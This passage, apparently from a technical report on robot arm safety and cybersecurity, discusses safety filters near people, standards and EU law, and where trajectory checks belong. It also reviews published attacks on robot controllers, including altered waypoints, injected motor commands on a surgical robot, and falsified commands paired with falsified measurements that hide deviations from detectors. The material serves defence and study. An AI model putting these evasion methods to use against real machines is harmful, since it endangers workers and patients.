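Suppose the required minimum is 0.2 m, γ is 2 per second, and a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v plus the person's, so the rule becomes v + 1.6 ≤ 2 × (d − 0.2), or v ≤ 2d − 2 with d in metres and v in m/s. If the controller commands 0.8 m/s toward the person, the filter acts as follows:

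| Distance | Highest permitted speed toward the person | What the filter sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s, unchanged |
| 1.2 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0 m/s | The robot holds still |
| 0.9 m | −0.2 m/s | The robot backs away at 0.2 m/s |

If an altered trajectory commanded 1.6 m/s instead, the filter would reduce the speed to 1.0 m/s at 1.5 m and send the same commands as before at the shorter distances.

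The robot may be unable to do what the last row requires because the arm is at the end of its range, has a wall behind it, or cannot reverse quickly enough. The inequality then has no solution, and the filter needs a fallback, normally braking as hard as possible. This simple version also assumes the robot can change speed instantly, so a practical filter has to allow for braking time.

### An experiment with a moving person

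Parma and colleagues did this on a ceiling-mounted Universal Robots UR10e arm. Their h is the smallest distance that would occur if the robot began emergency braking now, minus 0.25 m. The prediction includes a reaction time of 0.15 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and the person's current acceleration, estimated by camera from 18 points on the body. The controller recalculates it 500 times a second.

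They compared three controllers on a pick-and-place task. The baseline kept the arm on its path and slowed it according to the formula for v_max, always assuming that the person walks at 1.6 m/s. A free filter made the smallest correction to the commanded acceleration and could push the arm off its path. A path-keeping controller could also slow the arm's progress along the path, and limited how far each joint could stray from it. Each controller ran in simulation for 15,000 s with the same recording of a person's movements.

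| | Baseline | Free filter | Path-keeping controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 62.9% | 92.9% |
| Average progress relative to the plan | 15% | Not applicable | 81% |
| Mean path error, simulated | No deviation allowed | 3.8 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Mean path error, real arm | No deviation allowed | 2.3 cm | 1.1 cm |

The path-keeping controller completed 19 times as many laps as the baseline. Part of this gap arises because the baseline uses a conservative formula that never allows the arm within 0.49 m of a person, even one who is standing still. The test also used a recorded person, who could not react to the robot as someone in a real cell would. Parma and colleagues list a permitted deviation of 4.43 rad (about 254 degrees) for the first two joints. If that unit is correct, the limit hardly restricted the arm, and the smaller path errors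 came mostly from slowing down.

In a test with a live person by Parma and colleagues, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving toward the person. This contradicts their conclusion that the method mathematically guarantees safety. The person had changed speed faster than the estimate could follow, and the arm, which was already braking, could not reverse in time. It usually began to back away soon afterwards. A larger minimum distance would make such moments rarer, but the arm would slow more. The guarantee depends on an accurate prediction of the person's movement and on a solution existing, and neither is certain.

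When no command satisfied the constraints, the controller fell back to braking as hard as the motors allowed. It repeated the previous command if the calculation ran out of time, which happened in 0.0004% of cycles. That would be about 30 times in a four-hour run.

Nobody altered a trajectory in this experiment, but the mean error of 11 mm is not far from the 16 mm by which the example arm misses its target when C moves by one degree. In a cell where the filter often pushes the arm aside, an operator could therefore easily mistake such an alteration for another correction. A log of every correction would help to tell them apart.

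### When a stop does harm

Stopping is usually the better response when an arm bolted to the floor exceeds a limit. It is simple to test, keeps the arm on its path, and draws attention to the fault. But a stopped arm can keep a person pinned against a fixture. Both parts of ISO 10218 therefore cover moving the robot without drive power, so that others can free a trapped person. An arm may also sag under its load when it loses power, and Part 1 requires the robot to hold a safe position in that case.

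A humanoid robot may fall if its motors switch off. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that the robot's stopping time depends on its balance and on where it is in its stride. The robot can also walk toward the light curtain, which adds its speed to the person's. The study limits this added speed by restricting the waypoints and the commanded speed, and it presents the resulting distance as a worst-case estimate, not a certified one. Altered waypoints would remove the restriction that the estimate depends on.

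An intruder can also use protective stops to halt production. A trajectory that breaks a speed limit on every cycle injures nobody but triggers a stop each time, and the restart interlock then requires a person to reset the robot. At the FANUC executive's figure of up to $20,000 a minute, five two-minute stops would cost up to $200,000. Operators facing these losses may be tempted to loosen the limits, which would leave the cell less protected against a more dangerous alteration.

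Correcting the command instead of stopping the robot keeps production going, but it also lets an intruder move the arm off its path by feeding the filter false data about where a person is. The filter also needs more sensors and software than a stop does, any of which can fail. A reasonable arrangement is to let a filter handle ordinary encounters with people and have a simpler safety controller stop the robot if the filter does not keep it within the limits.

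### Random faults and deliberate changes

Engineers rate safety functions by how often they are likely to fail. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the safety functions of a Class II robot must reach performance level d or safety integrity level 2. Both mean fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. Class I robots need only performance level b or safety integrity level 1.

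These ratings concern faults such as worn relays and broken wires. Two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours will rarely fail together. But someone who can change the settings of both can do so in the same minute, and failure rates don't measure how likely that is. Checksums, which Part 1 includes among the ways to verify safety settings, have a similar limitation. They reveal accidental corruption, but a person who enters a new speed limit through the normal software also gets a new, valid checksum.

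The rating is still useful against altered waypoints. A working speed monitor will stop an arm that moves too fast, whether the cause is a worn part, a programming mistake or an attack. The rating stops being informative when the attacker can also reach the monitor. BSI, the British standards body, publishes a technical specification on security weaknesses in safety-related control systems, including those an attacker can reach through other parts of the machine. How to protect the safety settings depends largely on where the check is located.

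### Cybersecurity in the standard and in EU law

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 did not mention cybersecurity. The 2025 edition adds requirements for it, which Part 1 limits to "the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". Hartmann and colleagues report that manufacturers have to assess cyber threats, secure the communication interfaces and authenticate users. They also have to encrypt communication if the assessment finds that a threat could create a security risk. The instruction handbook has to describe the protections against unauthorised access and the measures users need to take. Part 2 has its own cybersecurity clauses for the installation. The measures Hartmann and colleagues list control who can reach the robot, and do not include comparing a trajectory with an authorised copy.

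Protection against tampering will soon be a legal duty in the European Union. Under the section "Protection against corruption" in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery, connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software and changes to its configuration. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* describes this as making machine security part of machine safety.

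The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, and IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists the corrected dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified the rules on artificial intelligence, did not change this date. It requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August after the amendment took effect, confirms the 20 January date.

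Robots already on the market under the old directive can stay there, so many machines will lack these protections for years. It is also unclear how often a list of waypoints will count as critical data. If a cell is safe only because its program moves the robot slowly, as in the light-curtain example, there is a strong case that the program is critical. If a safety controller enforces the speed limit, the manufacturer could argue that only the controller's software and settings are critical. The waypoints might then have no specific legal protection, although changing them could still ruin the product.

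## Where the check has to sit

Suppose a checker on the planner's computer approves the example plan, but B then disappears on the way to the controller. The approval was correct, but the arm still hits the post. A check protects only against changes made before it, and only if the controller executes the same copy that the checker tested.

### The gap between check and use

Security engineers call this weakness time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as checking something that can change before its use "in a way that invalidates the results of the check".

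The gap between the check and the motion may last less than a millisecond if the check sits between the controller and the motors, or weeks if an operator checks a stored program once and runs it every day. A gap can also exist where there seems to be no delay. If the checker approves a plan file and the controller then opens the file separately, somebody may have replaced it in between. The checker can avoid this by passing the controller the copy it tested instead of the file's name.

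MITRE recommends locking the data before the check so that nobody can change it until the program has used it. Shortening the time between the check and the use makes an attack harder but "will not fix the problem". Another remedy is to check again after use, but this works better for files than for robots, because the arm may already have hit an obstacle.

A check in the planner finds accidental mistakes while they are still easy to fix, and does no harm as long as nobody relies on it to catch later changes. The catalogue's most basic advice, to leave out the early check because it can create a false sense of security, therefore seems too strict for robots.

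### Four places for a check

| Place | Information available | Time to answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the planner | The whole trajectory, the task and the obstacle map | Often seconds, before the arm moves | Changes to the plan in storage or in transit |
| At the controller's input | The whole trajectory as received, the arm's configuration and the interpolation settings; obstacles only if it has a map | A fraction of a second, before the arm moves | Changes inside the controller |
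| Beside the servo drives | The next setpoint or motor command, and the joint readings | About a millisecond | Where the motion is heading, and faults in the drives |
| In a separate safety controller | Measured motion, fixed zones and signals from sensors that detect people | Soon enough to stop the arm before it does harm | Wrong motions that stay within its limits |

The controller's input is a good place for the limit and collision checks because the whole trajectory is still available there and few later steps can change it. But the checker has to test the resulting motion, which may combine a new message with the trajectory already running. The ROS controller accepts even a message with a single waypoint.

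Suppose the example arm is half a second into its original plan, at 22.5 degrees and a reach of 0.7 m, when a message arrives that contains only C, due 1.5 s later. C is an authorised waypoint, and both joint speeds stay within their limits. But the arm now heads straight for C without first drawing in to B. Its reach at 45 degrees is 0.77 m, so the tip hits the post. A checker can detect this only if it starts from the arm's current configuration and tests the combined motion.

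Checks beside the drives also cover changes made inside the controller. ROS's *Joint Limits Interface*, an older software package, enforces joint limits close to this point, after the controllers have calculated their commands and as the software writes them to the hardware. It overwrites any command that breaks a limit. The newer framework described in ros2_control's *joint limiting* can enforce limits for all the hardware at once, but a line in the robot's description file can switch them off for a joint.

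A check this late gives very little warning of a collision. When the base turns at 0.785 rad/s, each setpoint is only 0.045 degrees beyond the previous one, but the base needs 2.9 degrees to stop, even when braking at its limit of 6 rad/s². If the checker only tested whether the next setpoint touches the post, it would detect the collision far too late to stop the arm. It would have to calculate at every step whether the arm could still stop in time, and it would need its own record of the post to do so.

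A safety controller avoids the gap for the quantities it measures, because it tests the motion rather than a command that somebody could still change. But its limits are coarse, and C at 91 degrees would pass. A reasonable division of work is to test the route at the controller's input, look for sudden jumps beside the drives, and leave protective zones and stops to the safety controller.

### Changed commands in a surgical robot

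*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) showed how much damage is possible in a short gap. The experiment used the RAVEN II, a research robot that a surgeon steers from a console. Its control software calculates new motor commands every millisecond and compares them with fixed thresholds before sending them to the motors.

The team changed commands after this comparison, and the robot's arms jumped by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds. Such a jump could perforate tissue during an operation. The changed commands still had the correct format, so a format check would not have caught them.

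The RAVEN II also has a separate safety processor that controls the brakes. The control software sends it a regular signal and stops sending when it detects an unsafe command, which makes the processor stop the robot. But if somebody changes a command after the software has checked it, the signal continues and the brakes stay off. A separate safety unit can detect such a change only if it measures the robot's motion independently.

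As a defence, Alemzadeh and colleagues built a dynamic model that predicts the effect of each command before the motors carry it out. The model starts from the current positions and speeds, applies the commanded torque and calculates the state one millisecond later. It covers the three of the arm's seven joints that mainly determine the tool's position. With the simplest calculation method, each prediction took 0.011 ms, about 1% of the control cycle. A more elaborate method took three times as long and was about as accurate.

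The detector was meant to catch any tool movement of more than 1 mm within one or two milliseconds, a threshold based on advice from surgeons. The team set the detector's alarm levels from 600 normal runs of the model. To reduce false alarms, the detector raised an alarm only if motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed were all abnormal.

They tested it in 1,925 runs with false surgeon inputs and 1,361 simulated runs with false motor commands, and compared it with the robot's existing checks:

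| Test and detector | Harmful runs detected | False alarms in harmless runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False inputs, dynamic model | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| False inputs, existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| False motor commands, dynamic model | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |
| False motor commands, existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |

The model's average accuracy of 90% has to be compared with that of a detector that never raises an alarm. The rates in the table imply that only about a fifth of the runs with false inputs and a third of those with false motor commands were harmful, so such a detector would have been correct in about 80% and 67% of them, respectively. The model's main advantage is that it caught many harmful runs that the existing checks missed. It could also do so before the arm jumped, while the existing checks often reacted only afterwards.

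The drawback is more false alarms. A rate of 12% would be hard to accept in an operating theatre, where each alarm could stop the robot during surgery. However, most of the harmless runs seem to have been attacks too weak to cause a jump, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use.

The alarm threshold also does not transfer directly to other robots. A movement of 1 mm in one or two milliseconds is a speed of 0.5 to 1 m/s, and the example arm's tip reaches 0.81 m/s in its normal swing. Even with suitable thresholds, this detector would accept the plan without B, because the arm moves smoothly until it hits the post.

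Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend placing the detector just before the commands reach the motors, because an attacker would then have to compromise hardware that is harder to access. In the RAVEN II, the last programmable part before the motor controllers is a simple 8-bit microcontroller, which might be too slow to run the model. They suggest running it on a separate, trusted hardware module instead.

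### A detector in protected hardware

An attacker who has taken over the controller's software could also disable a detector that runs there. *Janus*, by Longari, Jannone and colleagues, addresses this with Arm TrustZone, a processor feature that divides a chip into a normal part and a protected part. Software in the normal part cannot reach memory or devices assigned to the protected part.

The motor control code runs in the normal part. A protected timer, which the control code cannot block, regularly interrupts this code and starts the detector. The position and current sensors send their data directly to the protected part. If the detector finds an attack, it stops the motors, and the controller has to restart before work can continue.

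The detector uses a model of the arm to calculate a residual r, which estimates the torque that the model cannot explain. For one joint, it follows

dr/dt = K · (unexplained torque − r)

If a constant unexplained torque starts to act, the residual r rises toward the value of that torque, and a larger K makes it rise faster. Friction and model errors also produce a small residual, so the detector raises an alarm only when r exceeds a threshold.

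Longari and colleagues tested Janus on a simulated two-joint arm, which followed a straight line, a triangle, a square and an S-shaped path. Each run lasted ten seconds. They used three versions of the residual, one unfiltered and two smoothed in different ways.

Janus detected abrupt changes quickly. When the controller misread the arm's position by a fixed amount or with random noise, the alarm came within 0.08 s, before the tool had strayed more than 2.3 mm. When the controller sent a constant false torque to the motors, detection took 0.09 to 0.39 s, and the tool strayed 6 to 52 mm.

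Slow divergence was much harder to detect. Janus missed it in 14 of 24 tests in which the position used by the controller drifted gradually from the true one. In the worst case, the tool ended up 281 mm off its path without an alarm. The team argues that slow attacks could spoil products but pose a limited threat of physical damage. That is doubtful in a crowded cell. The planned gap between the example arm and the post at B is only 25 cm, so an error of 28 cm could close it.

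The runs without an attack produced no false alarms, but the team had chosen thresholds above the residuals from all four of these paths. A new path might produce a larger residual. The team also compared the measured and predicted torques of a real six-joint arm in normal operation, and found residuals about three orders of magnitude below the thresholds. This suggests that some robots could use tighter thresholds.

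On a real development board, one check took 1.408 ms, of which switching between the two parts of the processor took only 0.012 ms. A controller with a one-millisecond cycle could not run the check every cycle on this board. It could run the check every few cycles, but detection would be slower.

Janus treats the trajectory from the higher-level controller as correct, so it would let the plan without B start normally. Its method comes from collision detection and would register the force of the post as unexplained torque, but only once the arm had hit it. The protected hardware keeps an attacker from changing the detector but cannot correct a wrong reference trajectory. Janus also relies on its sensors, so false readings at the source could hide a wrong motion.

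### What authenticated messages establish

A digital signature can reveal changes made to a message on its way from the planner to the controller. The planner calculates the signature from the message and a private key, and the controller verifies it with the matching public key. If somebody changes B's reach from 0.5 m to 0.8 m on the way, verification fails.

SROS 2, a set of security tools for the current generation of ROS, combines several such methods. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *SROS2* that each participant proves its identity with a certificate, and the participants then agree on shared secrets. They use these to attach a message authentication code, a short value that nobody can calculate without the secrets. Access control limits which programs may send or receive which kinds of message. In the example, only the planner could send trajectories to the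 controller. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) adds that encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages or replaying old ones.

These protections verify that the message came from an approved sender and did not change in transit, but not that the plan is safe. If somebody alters the plan inside the planner's computer, the planner sends the altered version with a valid authentication code. If the planner resends an old plan, the controller also treats it as a new, genuine message. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) attacked a real arm and got the same results with SROS 2 on and off, because SROS 2 protects messages only once they enter the protected channel.

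How an operator sets up the system also matters. By default, any program can join a ROS 2 network without authentication. Programs in one process share one set of permissions, so a camera program in the planner's process may also send trajectories. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also list key renewal and secure key distribution as areas that need more work. Sabouri reports that in 2022 researchers found three design flaws in SROS 2 that could let someone keep access without authorisation, and that stolen keys let an intruder pose as a trusted program.

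A signature gives more protection if it comes from the checker. A separate computer could test each plan and sign the copy that passed, and the controller would refuse any plan without this signature. An intruder in the planner's computer could still propose the plan without B, but a checker with a correct map would not sign it. The signature should cover the whole command, including its tolerances and start time, since changing these can also affect safety. It should also include the run's identifier and an expiry time, so that nobody can reuse an old plan. The check would still miss changes made inside the controller, because they happen after it.

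### What the checker has to trust

Moulard, Hortala and colleagues (2019), in *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model*, a draft list of threats and defences, recommend that every component validate the messages it receives, even from other parts of the same robot. But the checker needs data for this validation, and an error in that data can make a dangerous plan look safe:

| Input | Error in the example | Result |
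|---|---|---|
| Limits | Both speed limits are twice their true value | The plan with halved times passes at constant speed |
| Robot model | The model arm is 20 cm too short | The plan without B appears to clear the post by 5 cm |
| Payload | The stored load is 2 kg instead of 5 kg | A turn that needs 24 N·m appears to need 9.7 N·m |
| Obstacle map | The post is 20 cm too far from the base | The plan without B appears to clear the post by 5 cm |
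| Clock | A run-time monitor's clock runs 20% fast | At halved times, the joints appear to move at 1.31 rad/s and 0.67 m/s, both within their limits |

Several of these inputs may be stored in the same place. Moulard and colleagues point out that the file describing a ROS robot contains its joint limits and is usually stored in the robot's own file system. Someone who can change that file could remove the limits. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) lists other ways to tamper with such inputs, including firmware altered to change safety limits and false sensor data that corrupts the robot's picture of its surroundings.

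A run-time monitor needs a clock to calculate speed, and a controller needs one to reject expired plans. This need is easy to overlook because a check of a finished plan uses the times in the message. Moulard and colleagues warn that false time from the network can make expired certificates acceptable again or distort the calculated interval between sensor readings. They recommend a hardware clock to reduce dependence on network time. The ROS controller keeps queued motion smooth when the system clock jumps, but this does not help a checker decide whether a plan has expired.

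The checker's inputs are best stored where the people and programs that write trajectories cannot change them. Moulard and colleagues advise restricting who can edit configuration data and logging every change. This is fairly simple for the mechanical limits and the arm's dimensions, which rarely change. The payload may change several times in one task, but the checker can test the stored value by comparing predicted and measured motor torque during a short, known movement. The obstacle map is the hardest to protect because it has to change whenever somebody moves an obstacle. Locking it would leave it out of date, so someone has to compare each new version with the actual cell before the checker uses it.

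## Alterations that stay inside every physical limit

Even if the checker has accurate limits and an up-to-date map, and runs where no intruder can reach it, it will still accept the example plan with C moved to 91 degrees. That change puts the hole 16 mm out of place.

### Why a wrong trajectory can pass

Better limits would not solve this problem, for the following reason:

1. A constraint check accepts every trajectory that stays within its limits.
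2. Those limits must leave room for every job that the robot may legitimately do.
3. In any single run, only one of those jobs is authorised.
4. If somebody replaces the authorised job with another permitted one, the check therefore accepts it.

The first premise is what a constraint check does, and the second is a practical requirement. If the arm drills at 91 degrees on Monday and at 90 degrees on Tuesday, a limit that rejects 91 degrees would stop Monday's work. The argument fails only for a robot that only ever does one job, because its limits could be tight enough to allow only that job.

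With cubic segments, the example arm's base can turn by up to 1 rad in the one second after B, so somebody could move C to as far as 102 degrees before the limit check rejected the plan. The tip would then stop 19 cm from its target.

Physical checks are still worth having, because a substituted plan must also avoid the mapped obstacles and respect the speed limits to pass them. The harm that a passing plan can still cause is mostly bad work, along with collisions with unmapped objects, such as a second arm at C.

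### A tube around the intended path

Nobody has to accept every feasible trajectory, though. The checker could accept only those that stay inside a narrow tube around the intended one:

|q(t) − q_ref(t)| ≤ ε for every joint at every time t

Here q is the joint's position in the trajectory under test, q_ref is its position in the intended trajectory, and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 degrees for the turning joint, the checker would reject the plan that ends at 91 degrees.

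This is a good defence, but it is no longer a purely physical check. Nothing about the motors, the post or the people nearby determines that the hole belongs at 90 degrees. That information has to come from a reference trajectory, which is a trusted copy of the intended one. Very tight limits fitted to a single job contain the same information implicitly.

The comparison is therefore only as trustworthy as the reference. If the reference arrives in the same message as the waypoints, an intruder can change both. Someone also has to update the reference whenever the job legitimately changes, which gives an intruder another chance to alter it. A reference doesn't help against a misled planner or a post that has moved, so the collision check is still necessary.

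If an operator runs the arm at half speed, it soon falls behind the reference trajectory and leaves the tube, even though it follows the right path. The checker could instead compare each configuration with the nearest point on the reference path, but it would then ignore timing, and only a separate speed limit could catch a plan that runs too fast.

### Tolerance and false alarms

The tolerance determines how large an alteration can pass. At C, the tip can be off by as much as

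√((0.9 m × turning tolerance in radians)² + (slide tolerance)²)

With tolerances of 0.01 rad and 5 mm, the tip could be about 10 mm out of place. If the checker used the 0.03 rad goal tolerance from the sample ROS configuration, the turning joint alone could put the tip 27 mm out of place, and the plan with C at 91 degrees would pass even with a perfect reference.

The smallest workable tolerance depends on what the checker compares. A plan that has just arrived should match its reference except for rounding, so the tolerance can be tiny. A tiny tolerance is harder to keep once legitimate corrections change the path. A camera-based correction may shift the target by a few millimetres because a part lies slightly out of place, and the safety filter that Parma and colleagues tested moved a real arm 11 mm off its path on average.

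Measured motion also contains tracking error and sensor noise. Suppose these make the example's turning joint differ from the reference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and the checker makes 20 independent comparisons a second:

| Tolerance | Largest unnoticed error at the tip | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3° | 4.7 mm | 194 |
| 0.4° | 6.3 mm | 4.6 |
| 0.5° | 7.9 mm | 0.04, or about one a day |

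Real errors usually last for several comparisons, so the alarms would come in bursts. A looser tolerance would still reduce false alarms but let larger alterations pass.

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests randomly changing the threshold each period. An alteration of 0.45 degrees would then usually pass when the tolerance is 0.5 degrees, but would probably raise an alarm when it is 0.3 degrees. However, the stricter periods bring back the false alarms.

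An intruder may go unnoticed even while setting off alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that raise no alarms from attacks that raise them at the detector's normal false-alarm rate. Operators used to four or five false alarms an hour would have no reason to take the same number more seriously during an attack.

### Sudden jumps and slow drift

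A simpler rule, which needs no reference, limits how far a joint may move from one command to the next. *Semantic-Aware Pre-Execution Validation for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) tested such a rule on a simulated five-joint arm, combined with an isolation forest, a statistical method that learns what normal data look like and flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. Both checks ran before the arm carried out each command.

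The step rule reliably blocked abrupt changes, but a slow drift spread over many commands could get past it. In the example arm, which receives a command every 50 ms, the base normally turns 2.25 degrees per command, so the limit has to be higher, perhaps 3 degrees. Moving C to 91 degrees raises the steps after B to 2.30 degrees, which is still well within the limit, but the extra 0.05 degrees per command adds up to a full degree over 20 commands.

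The researchers then added a rule that measures each command's total deviation from a trusted reference trajectory, so making the change gradually does not hide it. With a tolerance of 0.5 degrees, the rule would stop the example arm's drift after about half a second.

On the drift attack, the extended check reached an F1 score of 0.941 with a false-positive rate of 0.002, and it finished within the 50 ms control cycle. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of altered cases that the check catches:

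F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Since precision cannot exceed 1, a score of 0.941 implies a recall of at least 89%. The false-positive rate is harder to judge because it could apply to whole runs or to single commands. One false alarm in 500 normal runs is a rate many factories could accept, but if the rate applies to single commands, there would be about 144 false alarms an hour, too many for a check that stops the arm. The results come from simulation with one set of thresholds. An alteration smaller than the tolerance would still pass.

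Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, measured how small a deviation a detector can find without a reference trajectory. They added artificial deviations to recordings from the same type of surgical robot that Alemzadeh and colleagues used. A neural network scored each 227 ms window of data. They counted a deviation as detectable if an altered window scored higher than a normal one in at least 90% of random pairs.

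| Form of the deviation | Smallest detectable in the reported positions | Smallest detectable in the commands |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden step | 0.14 mm | 0.29 mm |
| Steady drift within the window | 1.30 mm | Not detectable at any size tested |
| Random noise | 0.03 mm | Not detectable at any size tested |

Zhang and colleagues treat 1 mm as the largest acceptable error in surgery, so a dangerous drift could be small enough to go unnoticed even in the reported positions. Because the commands come from a surgeon's hand, a slow drift in them can look like a change of posture, and added noise can look like tremor. A factory arm can have a reference because it repeats a known job, but nobody can write down a surgeon's movements in advance.

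The figures in the table are also optimistic, because ranking pairs of windows does not require an alarm threshold. The detector makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so one false alarm an hour would require a false-positive rate of about 0.006%. At every false-alarm limit the team's data could assess, the detector had no usable threshold for any of the three forms in the reported positions.

Comparing the desired joint positions with the reported ones revealed false motor torques at 0.53 mm but false desired positions only at 2.85 mm, because the motors follow a false position as accurately as a genuine one. A more precise controller therefore makes altered commands harder to detect this way.

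Other detectors have similar trouble. Janus, the detector in protected hardware, missed many slow divergences. Sabouri cites detection rates of 35 to 75% at a 5% false-alarm rate for standard detectors that compare measurements with a model, and lower rates when the attacker partly knows the model.

### When commands and measurements both change

Even a comparison with a perfect reference fails if false measurements match that reference. Suppose a remote computer controls the example arm by sending turning speeds, and somebody reverses the sign of every speed on the way. The arm swings to −90 degrees instead of 90. If the reported angles also have their signs reversed, the computer receives a reading of 90 degrees and detects no deviation.

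Researchers distinguish stealthy attacks from undetectable ones. According to *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026), they usually define a stealthy attack relative to a particular type of detector, so a different type may still catch it. An undetectable attack leaves no trace in the available signals, so no detector that relies on those signals can find it.

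Ueda and Blevins (2024), in *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks*, proved that such attacks are possible on robot arms under certain assumptions. The attacker must be able to change both the commands and the measurements, and the two changes must cancel exactly. The attacker must also know the arm's starting configuration, so that the first reported position looks right. The proof assumes that each joint moves at exactly the commanded speed, independently of the others. The attacker does not need to know the control rule or the intended trajectory.

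The researchers tested this on a six-joint FANUC arm that drew a smiley face. When they changed only the commands, a detector estimated the change and corrected for it, and the average error was 2.3 mm, compared with 1.7 mm in a normal run. When they changed the measurements too, the arm drew a wrong-sized, mirrored or slanted face, but the error the controller measured stayed close to that of the normal run.

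Ueda and Kwon (2024) extended the method to wheeled robots and tested it on a TurtleBot 3, a small research robot. They again assumed that the attacker controls both channels, knows the starting position and knows how commands produce motion. Ueda explains in *Georgia Tech Researchers Expose Hidden Cybersecurity Risk in Mobile Robots* (Troha, 2026) that the attacker does not need mechanical details such as wheel size. This is because of symmetry, meaning that a mirrored or scaled motion obeys the same equations as the original. The results do not show that every robot has a suitable symmetry. Georgia Tech's *Cyberattack resilient motion control* lists an October 2026 paper on a version of the method that changes over time and removes earlier timing constraints.

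Perfect concealment is hard to maintain on real machines. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) found slight traces of a similar attack in a vehicle's measurements, because the attacker's linear model did not match the vehicle exactly. Such traces reveal an attack only if they exceed the detector's tolerance. Scaling a motion up increases joint speeds, so a speed limit enforced at the robot itself might stop it, but a mirrored motion would pass because it has the same joint speeds as the original.

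The attacker must also falsify every measurement that would reveal the changed motion, as in an example from *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025). One trustworthy sensor, such as the camera that watches the arm directly in *ViSTR-GP* (2025), can therefore be enough to expose the attack.

Ueda and Kwon propose another defence, a state monitoring signature function. It produces a signature from the robot's state that simple scaling or mirroring cannot easily imitate. Troha notes that an attacker who observes enough signatures might learn the function, so operators would have to change it often.

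### Motions that leave no room to hide

A second sensor can miss a deviation if it measures a quantity that the deviation doesn't change. A trusted sensor on the example arm's slide would read 0.9 m at C whether the base was at 90 or 91 degrees.

In *Secure Trajectory Planning Against Undetectable Spoofing Attacks*, Liu, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2019) worked out when this happens for a mobile robot on a flat surface. The robot has a satellite receiver that gives its position and a radio sensor that gives its distance from a base station. The attacker knows the planned trajectory in advance and can falsify the satellite position and the commands, but not the radio reading. Both sensors are noise-free.

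With only the satellite receiver, the attacker can hide any deviation by reporting the planned position. The radio sensor restricts this. To remain undetected, the robot must satisfy two conditions at every moment:

p · p = p_n · p_n and v · p = v_n · p_n

Here p and v are the actual position and velocity, measured from the base station, and p_n and v_n are the planned ones. The robot must be at the planned distance from the station and move toward or away from it at the planned speed. It can still move sideways around the station, so a robot that should be standing still could end up on the opposite side without changing either reading.

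Liu and colleagues then looked for planned trajectories that make any deviation detectable. They proved that the robot must always accelerate as hard as it can, straight toward the station or straight away from it, and must never pass through the station. An undetected deviation has to match the planned acceleration along that line, so if the plan uses all the available acceleration, the robot has none left for moving sideways. In the simulations, lower planned acceleration allowed larger undetected deviations.

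Few robots could work this way all the time, because a robot that starts at rest can reach only points on the ray from the station through its starting position. Noise makes matters worse by giving the attacker some extra leeway.

In a numerical comparison, Liu and colleagues report a maximum undetected deviation of 8.49 for a 1.5-second route and zero for a secure 3.84-second route. The 8.49 figure is inconsistent with their stated acceleration limit of 1, which would keep two motions with the same start within 2.25 of each other after 1.5 seconds. The proof, which does not depend on this comparison, suggests that planners could choose motions partly for how clearly the trusted sensors would show a deviation.

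### Scaling down suspicious commands

A system can also limit the damage from an attack it fails to detect. *From Passive Monitoring to Active Defence* (Gualandi and Papadopoulos, 2026) studies an attacker who knows everything about the robot but can change only its sensor readings, not the trajectory itself.

The attack exploits the controller's corrections. If a reading drifts one degree too high, the controller turns the joint back by one degree, and the reading looks right again. A standard detector compares each new reading with a prediction based on earlier estimates. If the drift is slow enough, the estimates follow the false readings, and the difference stays within normal noise.

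The proposed defence adds a second prediction that uses only the commands and ignores the sensors. A score z measures how far the usual estimate has moved from this prediction, relative to normal uncertainty. The controller then multiplies its acceleration command by

f(z) = exp(−(z/z₀)⁸)

where z₀ is a constant that sets how much disagreement the controller tolerates. The factor is 0.996 when z is half of z₀, 0.37 when z equals z₀, and practically zero at one and a half times z₀. Normal motion is therefore almost unaffected. With the chosen settings, noise alone should push a command below 99.9% of its normal size only about once in 50 minutes.

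In simulation, a six-joint arm with a full length of 3 m was supposed to hold still. With the standard detector alone, the attacker moved the tip by up to 3.68 m without an alarm, about as far as with no detector. Command scaling reduced this to 1.5 m. An unexpected movement of that size could still injure someone, so the arm would also need its other safety limits.

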